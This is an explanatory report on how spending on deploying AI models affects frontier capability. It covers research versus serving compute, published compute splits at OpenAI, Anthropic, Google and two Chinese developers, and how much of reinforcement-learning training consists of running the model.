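# How spending on AI deployment feeds back into frontier capability

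## Deployment spending, research spending and the frontier

Developers of artificial intelligence use computing power both to build models, through experiments and training, and to run them for customers. Only building directly produces a more capable model. But paying customers bring in revenue, and serving customers may help the developer's later research in other ways, so spending on running today's models can have some effect on what later models can do. The size of this effect is disputed.

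### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the weights are adjusted to make rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the answer or running the code.

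Inference means running a trained model to get an output. When a person asks for a travel plan, for example, the model computes one while its weights stay fixed. The term applies no matter who makes the request. Reinforcement learning also involves a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored.

Both kinds of work run on AI accelerators, chips that perform many calculations at once. The most common is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, does a narrower range of arithmetic and can do it more efficiently, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a US government commission wrote for Congress. A developer can often move an accelerator from one kind of work to the other, so customers and researchers can end up competing for the same machine. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how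 much computing power is used* (2026) adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's widely used H100 GPU. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

### Why more research compute has meant better models

A developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more data. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the main source of progress for most of the past decade.

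Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how performance varies with training compute across 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They measured performance by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated training compute as six operations per weight for each unit of training text. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of techniques shared across the field, the know-how of particular companies, and features unique to a single model. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The training compute of the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over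 the period, while shared improvements in technique were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

That is a correlation on one benchmark, and the data stop in early 2025, around when developers began to get more of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. The study also counted only the final training run, which produces the released model, not research compute as a whole. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that such runs took roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that a model writes), and other research, which can include models that a company never releases.

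The claim that more research compute gives better models needs a separate argument from the claim that bigger training runs do. The simplest argument is that developers use experiments to learn which ideas deserve a big run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests a further reason. It attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. These are the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, some of the progress that seems to come from better algorithms is really due to scale. The 88 percent figure relies on extrapolation, though, and its exact value is sensitive to how performance scaled in the older design.

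### Four terms and three awkward cases

Four terms need fixed meanings.

- Frontier capability is what the most capable AI models in existence can do, whether or not anyone has released them.
- Research compute is computing power that goes to experiments, data generation and training. Company accounts call it R&D compute.
- Serving compute is computing power that answers customers' requests. Another name for it is external inference.
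- Deployment spending is the money that anyone spends on running AI models for users, including the chips they buy for that purpose.

The first definition is a little wider than the USCC one, which covers the most capable models "available at a given time", because it also includes models that only their developer's staff can use. The last definition, of deployment spending, is far wider than the serving compute of a few well-known companies. It includes, for example, what a bank spends to run a freely downloadable model on its own servers, even though the bank doesn't use a frontier developer's chips.

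Suppose a chip serves customers for sixteen hours a day and runs experiments for the other eight. Its use is then best measured by the hour. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job with its type, its time window and the GPU-hours it used. By that method, two thirds of the chip's time counts as serving compute and one third as research compute. Idle hours get their own category. The log shows how the chip was used, but not why the company has it. If the company bought it to meet daytime demand, the researchers' eight hours cost little more than electricity, and the researchers might not have had those hours without the customers. A developer also can't use every serving chip for research at night. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*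 (2026) notes that the developer may lack the control needed to move that capacity to research.

Recommender systems, the models that pick which posts and advertisements a person sees on a social media site, are harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the ones behind Instagram's feed as large transformers, the same basic design as a language model. It cites outside estimates that recommenders took about half of the AI compute of Instagram's owner, Meta, in mid-2025. Running a recommender for users is deployment spending. Training one is research in the everyday sense, but it does not count as frontier research compute because a more absorbing feed does not change what the best general model can do. The boundary is not always clear. Epoch AI admits that it cannot tell how much of the work at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, supports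 the parent company's core business, and it has no firm rule for which uses of chips count as "frontier".

When a developer's own researchers use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, the compute it uses is research compute, because the output goes into building the next model. This holds even though customers may use the same model, on the same sort of chip, for the same sort of request. Larsen and Dean classify internal coding agents as internal inference, which they count as capabilities work when it serves experiments, data generation or training. Inference therefore includes more than deployment. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* similarly distinguishes inference during external deployment from inference inside a training programme, and argues that the two would have quite different consequences.

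Published accounts often don't separate deployment spending from research spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) interprets Anthropic's figures as giving an upper bound on compute for paying customers and grouping free users, internal use and research together. Treating that whole group as research would overstate the amount spent on research.

### What the two sides claim

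On one view, only research compute advances the frontier, so headline figures for AI spending overstate progress. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but that figure greatly overstates the effort at the frontier. The five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used part of that to serve customers.

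This view is clearest in proposals for slowing AI down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a temporary pause on frontier improvements and suggests that one way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their compute on inference. That could work only if serving customers does little to advance the frontier while the rule is in force. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also separates research from serving customers when it asks who should give up compute for safety work. It assumes that taking compute from research slows capability gains, while taking it from customers reduces the service they receive.

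Few people hold this view in its strictest form. Larsen and Dean want developers to shift compute from capabilities research towards customers and safety, but they still include a separate category for customer traffic that a developer later trains on. In their hypothetical company disclosure, that category makes up 2 percent of all compute.

The opposing view is that deployment pays for later research and informs it, so this year's research budget would be smaller without earlier deployment. Epoch AI observes that rapid revenue growth, and the funding that comes with it, give OpenAI and Anthropic the means to secure a larger share of the world's chips. Developers also collect feedback from users and improve their systems in response, a practice that Bengio and colleagues include among the normal stages of development. A large market for accelerators may also make each one cheaper for researchers.

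These positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone can accept that no customer's request improves a model directly and still think that customers financed most of the research that did. The two sides disagree about two facts, how much research would have gone ahead without the customers and how much research the customers crowded out.

Spending on deployment can advance frontier capability through a few channels. Revenue can pay for research compute, and the expectation of revenue can attract outside capital. Records of what users do can become training data. Large chip orders can lower the cost of computing. Deployment can also slow frontier research by competing with it for chips, money and staff.

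### Gross and net contribution

An indirect contribution is an advance in frontier capability that deployment spending causes through one of these channels. Taken alone, it is a gross figure. The net contribution is what remains after subtracting whatever would have happened anyway and whatever deployment took away from research. Three questions lead from the gross figure to the net one:

1. Does the channel exist? Money, data or cheaper hardware has to reach frontier research in fact, and not merely in principle.
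2. Would the same thing have happened without it? Investors might have supplied the money, or hired workers the data.
3. What did it displace? Chips and engineers that serve customers are, for that time, unavailable for experiments.

An invented developer, Alder, shows how far apart the two figures can be. Last year Alder's customers paid it $7 billion, and the computing power to serve them cost $4 billion. The remaining $3 billion is its serving surplus, which is revenue left after paying for serving compute and before all other costs. Alder spent $1 billion of this surplus on sales staff and other product expenses. It put the other $2 billion into this year's research compute, and this is deployment's gross contribution to research. Investors added $6 billion, bringing the research compute budget to $8 billion.

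Now suppose Alder had never launched a product. Its investors, who want a stake in frontier research, would have put in another $1 billion. That would have replaced half of what customers contributed, and Alder would have spent $7 billion on research compute.

Displacement reduces the contribution further. In busy months, Alder's product team borrows chips that the research budget paid for. This use is worth $0.5 billion over the year, which leaves the researchers with $7.5 billion. They would have had $7 billion with no product, so the net contribution is $0.5 billion, a quarter of the gross figure.

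The result depends almost entirely on the guess about the investors. If they would have added nothing without the product, its net contribution is $1.5 billion. If they would have replaced the full $2 billion, the net contribution is minus $0.5 billion, and the product has set Alder's research back. The second question is usually the hardest to answer with data because nobody observes what would have happened without the product.

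A large increase in compute spending can also produce only a small gain in capability, because each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Suppose that training runs grow in proportion to research compute and that the relationship reported by Mertens and colleagues holds for Alder. Raising research compute spending from $6 billion to $8 billion would then lift a benchmark score of 50 percent to about 52.5 percent, and raising it from $7 billion to $7.5 billion would lift the score to about 50.6 percent. Both estimates depend on those two assumptions.

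A gain for one company also does not automatically move the frontier. Alder's extra research advances it directly only if Alder has the best models, or if the developers of the best models learn from its findings. A company two years behind would be using the same money to catch up. Alder's deployment spending can also displace research at other companies. If Alder orders chips to serve its customers, and a stronger rival wanted those chips for experiments, Alder can gain while the frontier advances more slowly.

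## How leading developers divide their computing power

Alder's research budget is invented. Real developers rarely publish theirs, so outsiders rely on leaked investor documents, stock-market prospectuses and executives' remarks. These figures help gauge the size of each channel from deployment to research. For example, an extra $1 billion would have added a fifth to OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but only an eighth in 2025.

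### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI gave investors financial documents, which journalists also saw. The company put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years", which means the figure was one year's portion of a larger cost. Epoch AI guessed that the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. Adding the training figure gives $5 billion for research compute, or 74 percent of the compute total. The guess makes little difference to that share, which would be 69 percent without doubling and 77 percent with a three-year schedule.

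The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they probably leave out a good deal of the computing used to run models for users. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and paid for that computing itself. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's bill was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's. If it was as large, research accounted for only 58 percent of the compute behind OpenAI's models.

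A year later, in 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on compute, and Epoch AI estimates that about $8 billion of it, or half, went to research. Research spending had grown by about 60 percent, while its share of the total had fallen by roughly 25 percentage points. About two thirds of the increase in OpenAI's compute spending went to serving customers. That alone doesn't show that serving customers left researchers with fewer chips, because OpenAI might have rented fewer chips without those customers.

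Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That total covers both research and serving. An even split would give research $25 billion, but research's share changed so much between 2024 and 2025 that it would be risky to assume it has stayed the same since.

### The part that goes to final training runs

The estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The three low values give a cost of about $130 million, and the three high values give about $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all of the company's final runs that year is around $500 million, so the true share could easily be half or twice the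 estimate.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, offer a check. Both disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and they publish most of their models, which makes the final runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu began with the number of arithmetic operations in each run and converted it to dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

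Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For example, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 25 percent utilisation, would need about 1.1 million hours for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Companies pay for research some months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later.

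The researchers found that final training runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research compute and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. They had expected higher shares at companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. Of the two, only MiniMax fits that expectation, and its result depends on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

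Three companies are too few to show how catching up affects the split, but at all three, final training runs take the smaller share. If this is also true of other developers, extra research money from deployment mostly pays for experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

### Anthropic's accounts and its July snapshot

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and Epoch AI treats that sum as the company's research compute. Spending on serving models is inferred from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. On revenue of $4.5 billion, those costs come to $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI counts all of them as compute. Research therefore accounted for 60 percent of the $6.8 billion total, which matches The Information's figure for Anthropic's whole cloud bill that year.

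The 2026 figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October, ahead of its stock-market listing. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This fits earlier reports, cited by Epoch AI, of about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the money went to research and that an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

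If that is right, Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than the $4.1 billion it spent in all of 2025, since even a bare majority of $8.945 billion is more than that. But the line between research and serving is uncertain. If Anthropic's figures group free users and internal use with research, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* interprets them, then "less than a third" is an upper limit only on the share used for paying customers, and the other $6 billion or so includes an unknown amount of ordinary serving.

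Anthropic has also published a breakdown of its research compute. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes a set of metrics and gives figures from inside the company. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of research compute and research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

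Both figures are shares of research compute, so the shares of the company's total compute are smaller. If research took two thirds of the total that week, safety work used 4 percent of it and AI-driven research 8 percent. The figures also cover only one week, so a large training run that started or stopped in mid-July could have changed either share considerably.

Anthropic cautions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure the company's overall safety effort. A similar caveat applies to the AI-driven share. Anthropic separately estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, but that estimate comes from a sample of tasks, and a task can take much of an engineer's time while using very little compute.

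### What Google discloses

The finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and the other half to internal uses. Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies and runs Gemini, Google's own family of models, for business customers. The internal half includes Google DeepMind's research as well as consumer chatbots, search and advertising. The split therefore doesn't show how much compute went to research and how much to serving models.

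Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work, including serving its models, used about 35 percent of the cloud half of Google's operating chips and 57 percent of the internal half. That comes to 46 percent of the total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.0 to 2.55 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that the shares involve a lot of guesswork.

The evidence on DeepMind's research alone is weaker still. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports a cost called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research but also covers staff, legal costs and philanthropy. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Epoch AI infers from this figure that DeepMind's research used roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, or 63 percent of its central estimate for DeepMind's total compute. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, gives a higher estimate for DeepMind training of about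 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Research therefore probably took more than half of DeepMind's compute, although 1 million would be only about 40 percent if DeepMind's total were at the top of the estimated range.

Google expects the cloud share to be just over half in 2026. Its spending on Alphabet-level activities reached $5.4 billion in the first quarter, about 29 percent above the quarterly average for 2025. This suggests that research spending is growing, but it doesn't show what share of compute goes to research.

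The table gives the splits for which dollar figures exist. The research share is research compute divided by research and serving compute together.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Epoch AI |
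| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Over half of $8.945 billion | Under a third | Uncertain boundary | Downing |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

Denain and Wu give almost the same research figure for MiniMax, $141 million, but for twelve months that include the nine in the table. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in the last quarter of 2024, one of the two figures must be wrong. Z.ai's 95 percent research share reflects how few customers it was serving more than how much research it did, since its research spending was a small fraction of OpenAI's.

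### Why the same dollar buys different amounts of research

Dollars are a poor measure of computing when companies pay different prices. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's, yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic ended the year with about 68 percent as many H100-equivalents. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which can be cheaper than Nvidia's. Google has a larger advantage because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half the price of renting Nvidia chips. A billion dollars could therefore buy more than twice as much research computing at Google DeepMind as at a developer that rents Nvidia chips.

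Counting chips avoids the price problem, but an H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed, and real work runs well below that. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training at the two Chinese companies, and less for reinforcement learning. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. For example, if final runs took 10 percent of spending and ran at 30 percent utilisation, while everything else ran at 15 percent, they would perform about 18 percent of the operations.

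Companies also differ in what they count as research and serving compute. Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies offer its models through their own services, which Epoch AI estimates took about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI's accounts left out the equivalent computing at Microsoft. Leaving it out of Anthropic's total too would raise Anthropic's research share from 60 to about 67 percent, so the difference between the two companies in 2025 was probably larger than the table shows. Z.ai's research figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware it owns.

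These problems make a gap of five or ten points between two companies hard to interpret. They are less likely to explain the fall in OpenAI's research share, because that comparison covers a single company that rented nearly all its chips in both years. However, the 2024 figure rests on a guess about amortisation, and the accounts may have changed.

### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

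This section covers a minority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta) together accounted for under half of it at the end of 2025.

The estimate of the world total starts from chip sales. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumed a delay of one quarter, which leaves about 16 million in operation. A delay of two quarters would leave about 12 million.

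The main evidence for OpenAI's computing power is its disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided this capacity among generations of Nvidia chips according to what Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, then used each type's power draw to work out how many chips it could run. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million, is less reliable because the power figure behind it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000, mostly at two sites in Memphis.

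Epoch AI concluded that these three companies had 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating compute. Cloud companies' own services running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add as much as 5 percent. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guessed that their frontier laboratories used about half of that, adding roughly 15 percent. The total is therefore roughly 35 to 50 percent.

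As a rough check, Epoch AI's later central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of a world total of 16 million. If a longer installation delay reduced the world total to 12 million, the share would be 51 percent, although the delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. The share is therefore probably under half, but this depends on how quickly data centres put new chips to work.

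Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full account of the rest. Likely uses include training and serving language models at smaller developers, and running freely downloadable models. Other chips run recommender systems, generate images and sound, or work on biology and robotics. Some of this is research, but little of it is research on frontier models.

The share of the world's compute that goes to frontier research is smaller still. OpenAI's research used about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Applying Anthropic's 60 percent research share to its year-end chips gives about 700,000, and DeepMind's research may have used about 1 million. Together these make up about 16 percent of the world's 16 million. Counting every chip at xAI and Meta's laboratory as research would raise the share to 27 percent, though that is surely too generous. A sixth to a quarter is a reasonable rough range for these five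 companies, but each company's estimate could be far off.

### How fast the leaders' compute is growing

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

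Spending has risen faster than forecast. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026). Subtracting the $50 billion that Brockman gave for OpenAI leaves about $15 billion for Anthropic, but Anthropic spent roughly $19 billion in the first nine months. Its prospectus lists about $800 billion in chip contracts, according to Downing.

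Growth at this pace can't continue indefinitely by taking a larger share of existing supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, fourfold growth would require the world's annual spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. The leaders' research compute could still grow faster than their total compute for a while, but only if they used a smaller share of the total to serve customers.

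## Training work that consists of running the model

Companies divide computing power between research and serving in their accounts. A few years ago, this nearly matched the division between training and inference, because most training compute went to pre-training, in which language models generate almost nothing. Now that reinforcement learning has grown, a large part of training consists of inference.

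### One step of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, compared 80 methods for making this kind of training cheaper and described the loop behind them. Engineers call one pass through the loop a step. It has five stages:

1. The training program picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
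2. The current model attempts each task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
3. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward.
4. The program works out which rollouts did better than expected and adjusts the weights to make them more likely.
5. It copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

A common method for the fourth stage, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task:

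advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and solves it 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the developer has paid for 16 attempts that do nothing to improve the model.

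The second stage is entirely inference. The third is also inference if a model judges the answers, but for many tasks a simple program can judge them with very little compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of two Cantonese reasoning models, reports that scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. Scoring takes longer when it requires running a large software test. The update starts by running the model on each rollout again, which is the same calculation as inference. Only the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, has no counterpart in serving.

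Rollouts also go out of date quickly, because every update changes the model that produced them. A developer can reuse a web page in many training runs, but needs fresh rollouts at nearly every step.

### How long generation takes

In most published measurements, generating rollouts takes between half and nine tenths of training time. Much of the variation comes from the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent for a code model and 91 percent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share was over 95 percent. Gholipour and colleagues tested shorter answers, like those in a commercial product, and found 49 percent, rising to 58 percent when the answers included longer reasoning.

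Generation is also the largest stage for fairly small models. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports a share of at least 50 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64 percent for one with 7 billion. The share is at the higher end for agents that take many actions in a row. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports over 70 percent for two models that learned to play a simple game and carry out simulated household tasks.

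The share of time spent generating can change greatly within a single model's training. In the Cantonese project, the larger model spent 23 percent of the time generating and 41 percent updating its weights in an early stage with short answers. In a later stage with long answers, generation took 87 percent. Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring used 1,697 GPU-hours across the project's two models, about five times as much as all the team's other training, not counting the original pre-training of the models the team started from.

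Most of the models in these papers have 32 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by frontier standards. No comparable breakdown is public for a frontier model. Longer reasoning would raise the share of training work that consists of running the model, but the leading developers may have lowered it by removing more of the waste.

### Why generation takes more time than its operations suggest

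The share of training work that consists of running the model is very different when measured in arithmetic operations rather than hours. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters that attempts 512 tasks 16 times each produces 8,192 rollouts. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives a batch of about 8,000 as typical for a model of this size. If each rollout is 8,000 tokens long, the total is about 65.5 million tokens.

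By a common approximation, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one. The operations in this step are then:

- generation: 2 × 32 billion × 65.5 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁸
- update: 6 × 32 billion × 65.5 million ≈ 12.6 × 10¹⁸

Generation is a quarter of the total for any model size and any number of rollouts, because both cancel out of the ratio.

Generation's share of the time is larger because chips run far below their peak speed while generating. To produce one token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and does only about two operations with each. During an update, it can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at once. Generating many rollouts in parallel narrows the gap, but *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main limit on rollouts, as it is when serving customers.

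Chips also lose time waiting for the longest answers. In one step that *EfficientRollout* examined, half of the requests finished within 10 seconds and 99 percent within 30, but the last took about 123, so for three quarters of the rollout phase, at most 1 percent of requests were still running. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76 percent of the rollout phase.

The table shows the example at different levels of utilisation. It assumes a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second that runs at 30 percent utilisation during the update.

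| Utilisation in generation | Chip-hours generating | Chip-hours updating | Generation's share of time | Overall utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 | 11.8 | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 11.8 | 11.8 | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 23.6 | 11.8 | 67% | 13% |
| 1% | 118 | 11.8 | 91% | 3.6% |

Denain and Wu give two ranges for overall utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. In this example, the first range would mean generation takes 50 to 88 percent of the time, and the second 75 to 98 percent. Nearly all published measurements are in or close to the first range. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so when the same chips do both jobs, the share of time is a better guide to spending than the share of operations.

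The example leaves out some inference. Agents often reread their whole history at each turn, and relating distant tokens to one another takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. The example also assumes that the developer trains on every rollout, but some methods keep generating rollouts until they have enough tasks with both good and bad attempts. Gao and colleagues saw one such run produce up to 5.7 times the requested number of rollouts in a step. If the developer trained only on the requested number, generation would account for about two thirds of the operations in that step.

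### Data that a model writes for later training

Most reinforcement learning uses a rollout once or a few times and then discards it. A developer can also save what a model writes and use it as synthetic data in other stages of training. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did this repeatedly with an agent that operates computers by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

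The team trained a first version of the agent on tutorials, demonstrations from the internet and recordings of people explaining their reasoning as they worked. The agent then attempted new tasks, and a validator scored each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The team added the passing attempts to the fine-tuning set, which teaches the model to imitate good examples, and the failed ones to the continual pre-training set, which teaches it broader knowledge. They then retrained the model on the larger sets and used the new version to generate the next batch of attempts. A better model passes the validator more often, so each cycle should produce more good examples than the one before.

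ByteDance's data cycle for UI-TARS-2 needed no customers, though sessions with real users could feed a similar one. It did need a lot of computing besides running the model, because ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines with Windows, Ubuntu and Android for the agent to operate. UI-TARS-2 clearly outperformed its predecessor, but the team had also changed the reinforcement learning and the environments, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data cycle alone.

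Generation's share of operations depends on how much of the output a developer keeps and how often it trains on it. If a model trains once on everything it generates, generation takes a quarter of the operations, as in the earlier example. If only one token in ten passes the filter, each token kept takes 20N operations to generate and 6N to train on, so generation takes 77 percent. If the model trains four times on everything it generates, generation takes 8 percent. It isn't publicly known which case is closest to frontier practice.

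### Agents that help with the research

Research compute also includes inference by the coding agents that a developer's researchers use. An agent may go through many rounds of reading training code, writing a change, running it and reading the error messages, none of which updates the agent's weights.

The 12 percent of research compute that Anthropic attributed to AI-driven research may include experiments that agents launched as well as the agents' own inference. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Customer prices include a profit margin, so this value overstates what OpenAI spends on the computing. At that pace, agents that started with 12 percent of a fixed research budget would use all of it in about three months, so the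 doubling can't continue for long without a much larger budget or cheaper inference.

### What training gains from serving technology

Researchers can train models using technology that companies developed to serve customers. According to Gholipour and colleagues, rollouts often run on vLLM or SGLang, the same software that many companies use to deploy models. An improvement to either one can speed up both training and deployment.

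In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast program guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which is quicker than producing them one at a time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested this in two training runs. Generation time fell from 100 to 57 seconds per step in one run and from 134 to 87 in the other. The update still took about 31 seconds, so the whole step became only 1.41 and 1.35 times as fast. Accuracy on a mathematics test was nearly the same throughout training with and without the technique.

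Chips with faster or larger memory should help too, since memory limits generation. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as before. If rollouts sped up by the same factor, and generation took 70 percent of a training step, the step would run about 1.4 times as fast. But Li's index measures capacity to serve agents, and the gain for rollouts could be smaller.

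Serving software sometimes needs changes before it suits training. Customers want the first words quickly, while a training run has to wait for the slowest rollout in the batch. The trainer can also choose the order of the tasks, which a company can't do with customers' requests. Even with identical weights, the serving and training software can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Customers would never notice, but the training update uses those probabilities, so the mismatch can distort what the model learns.

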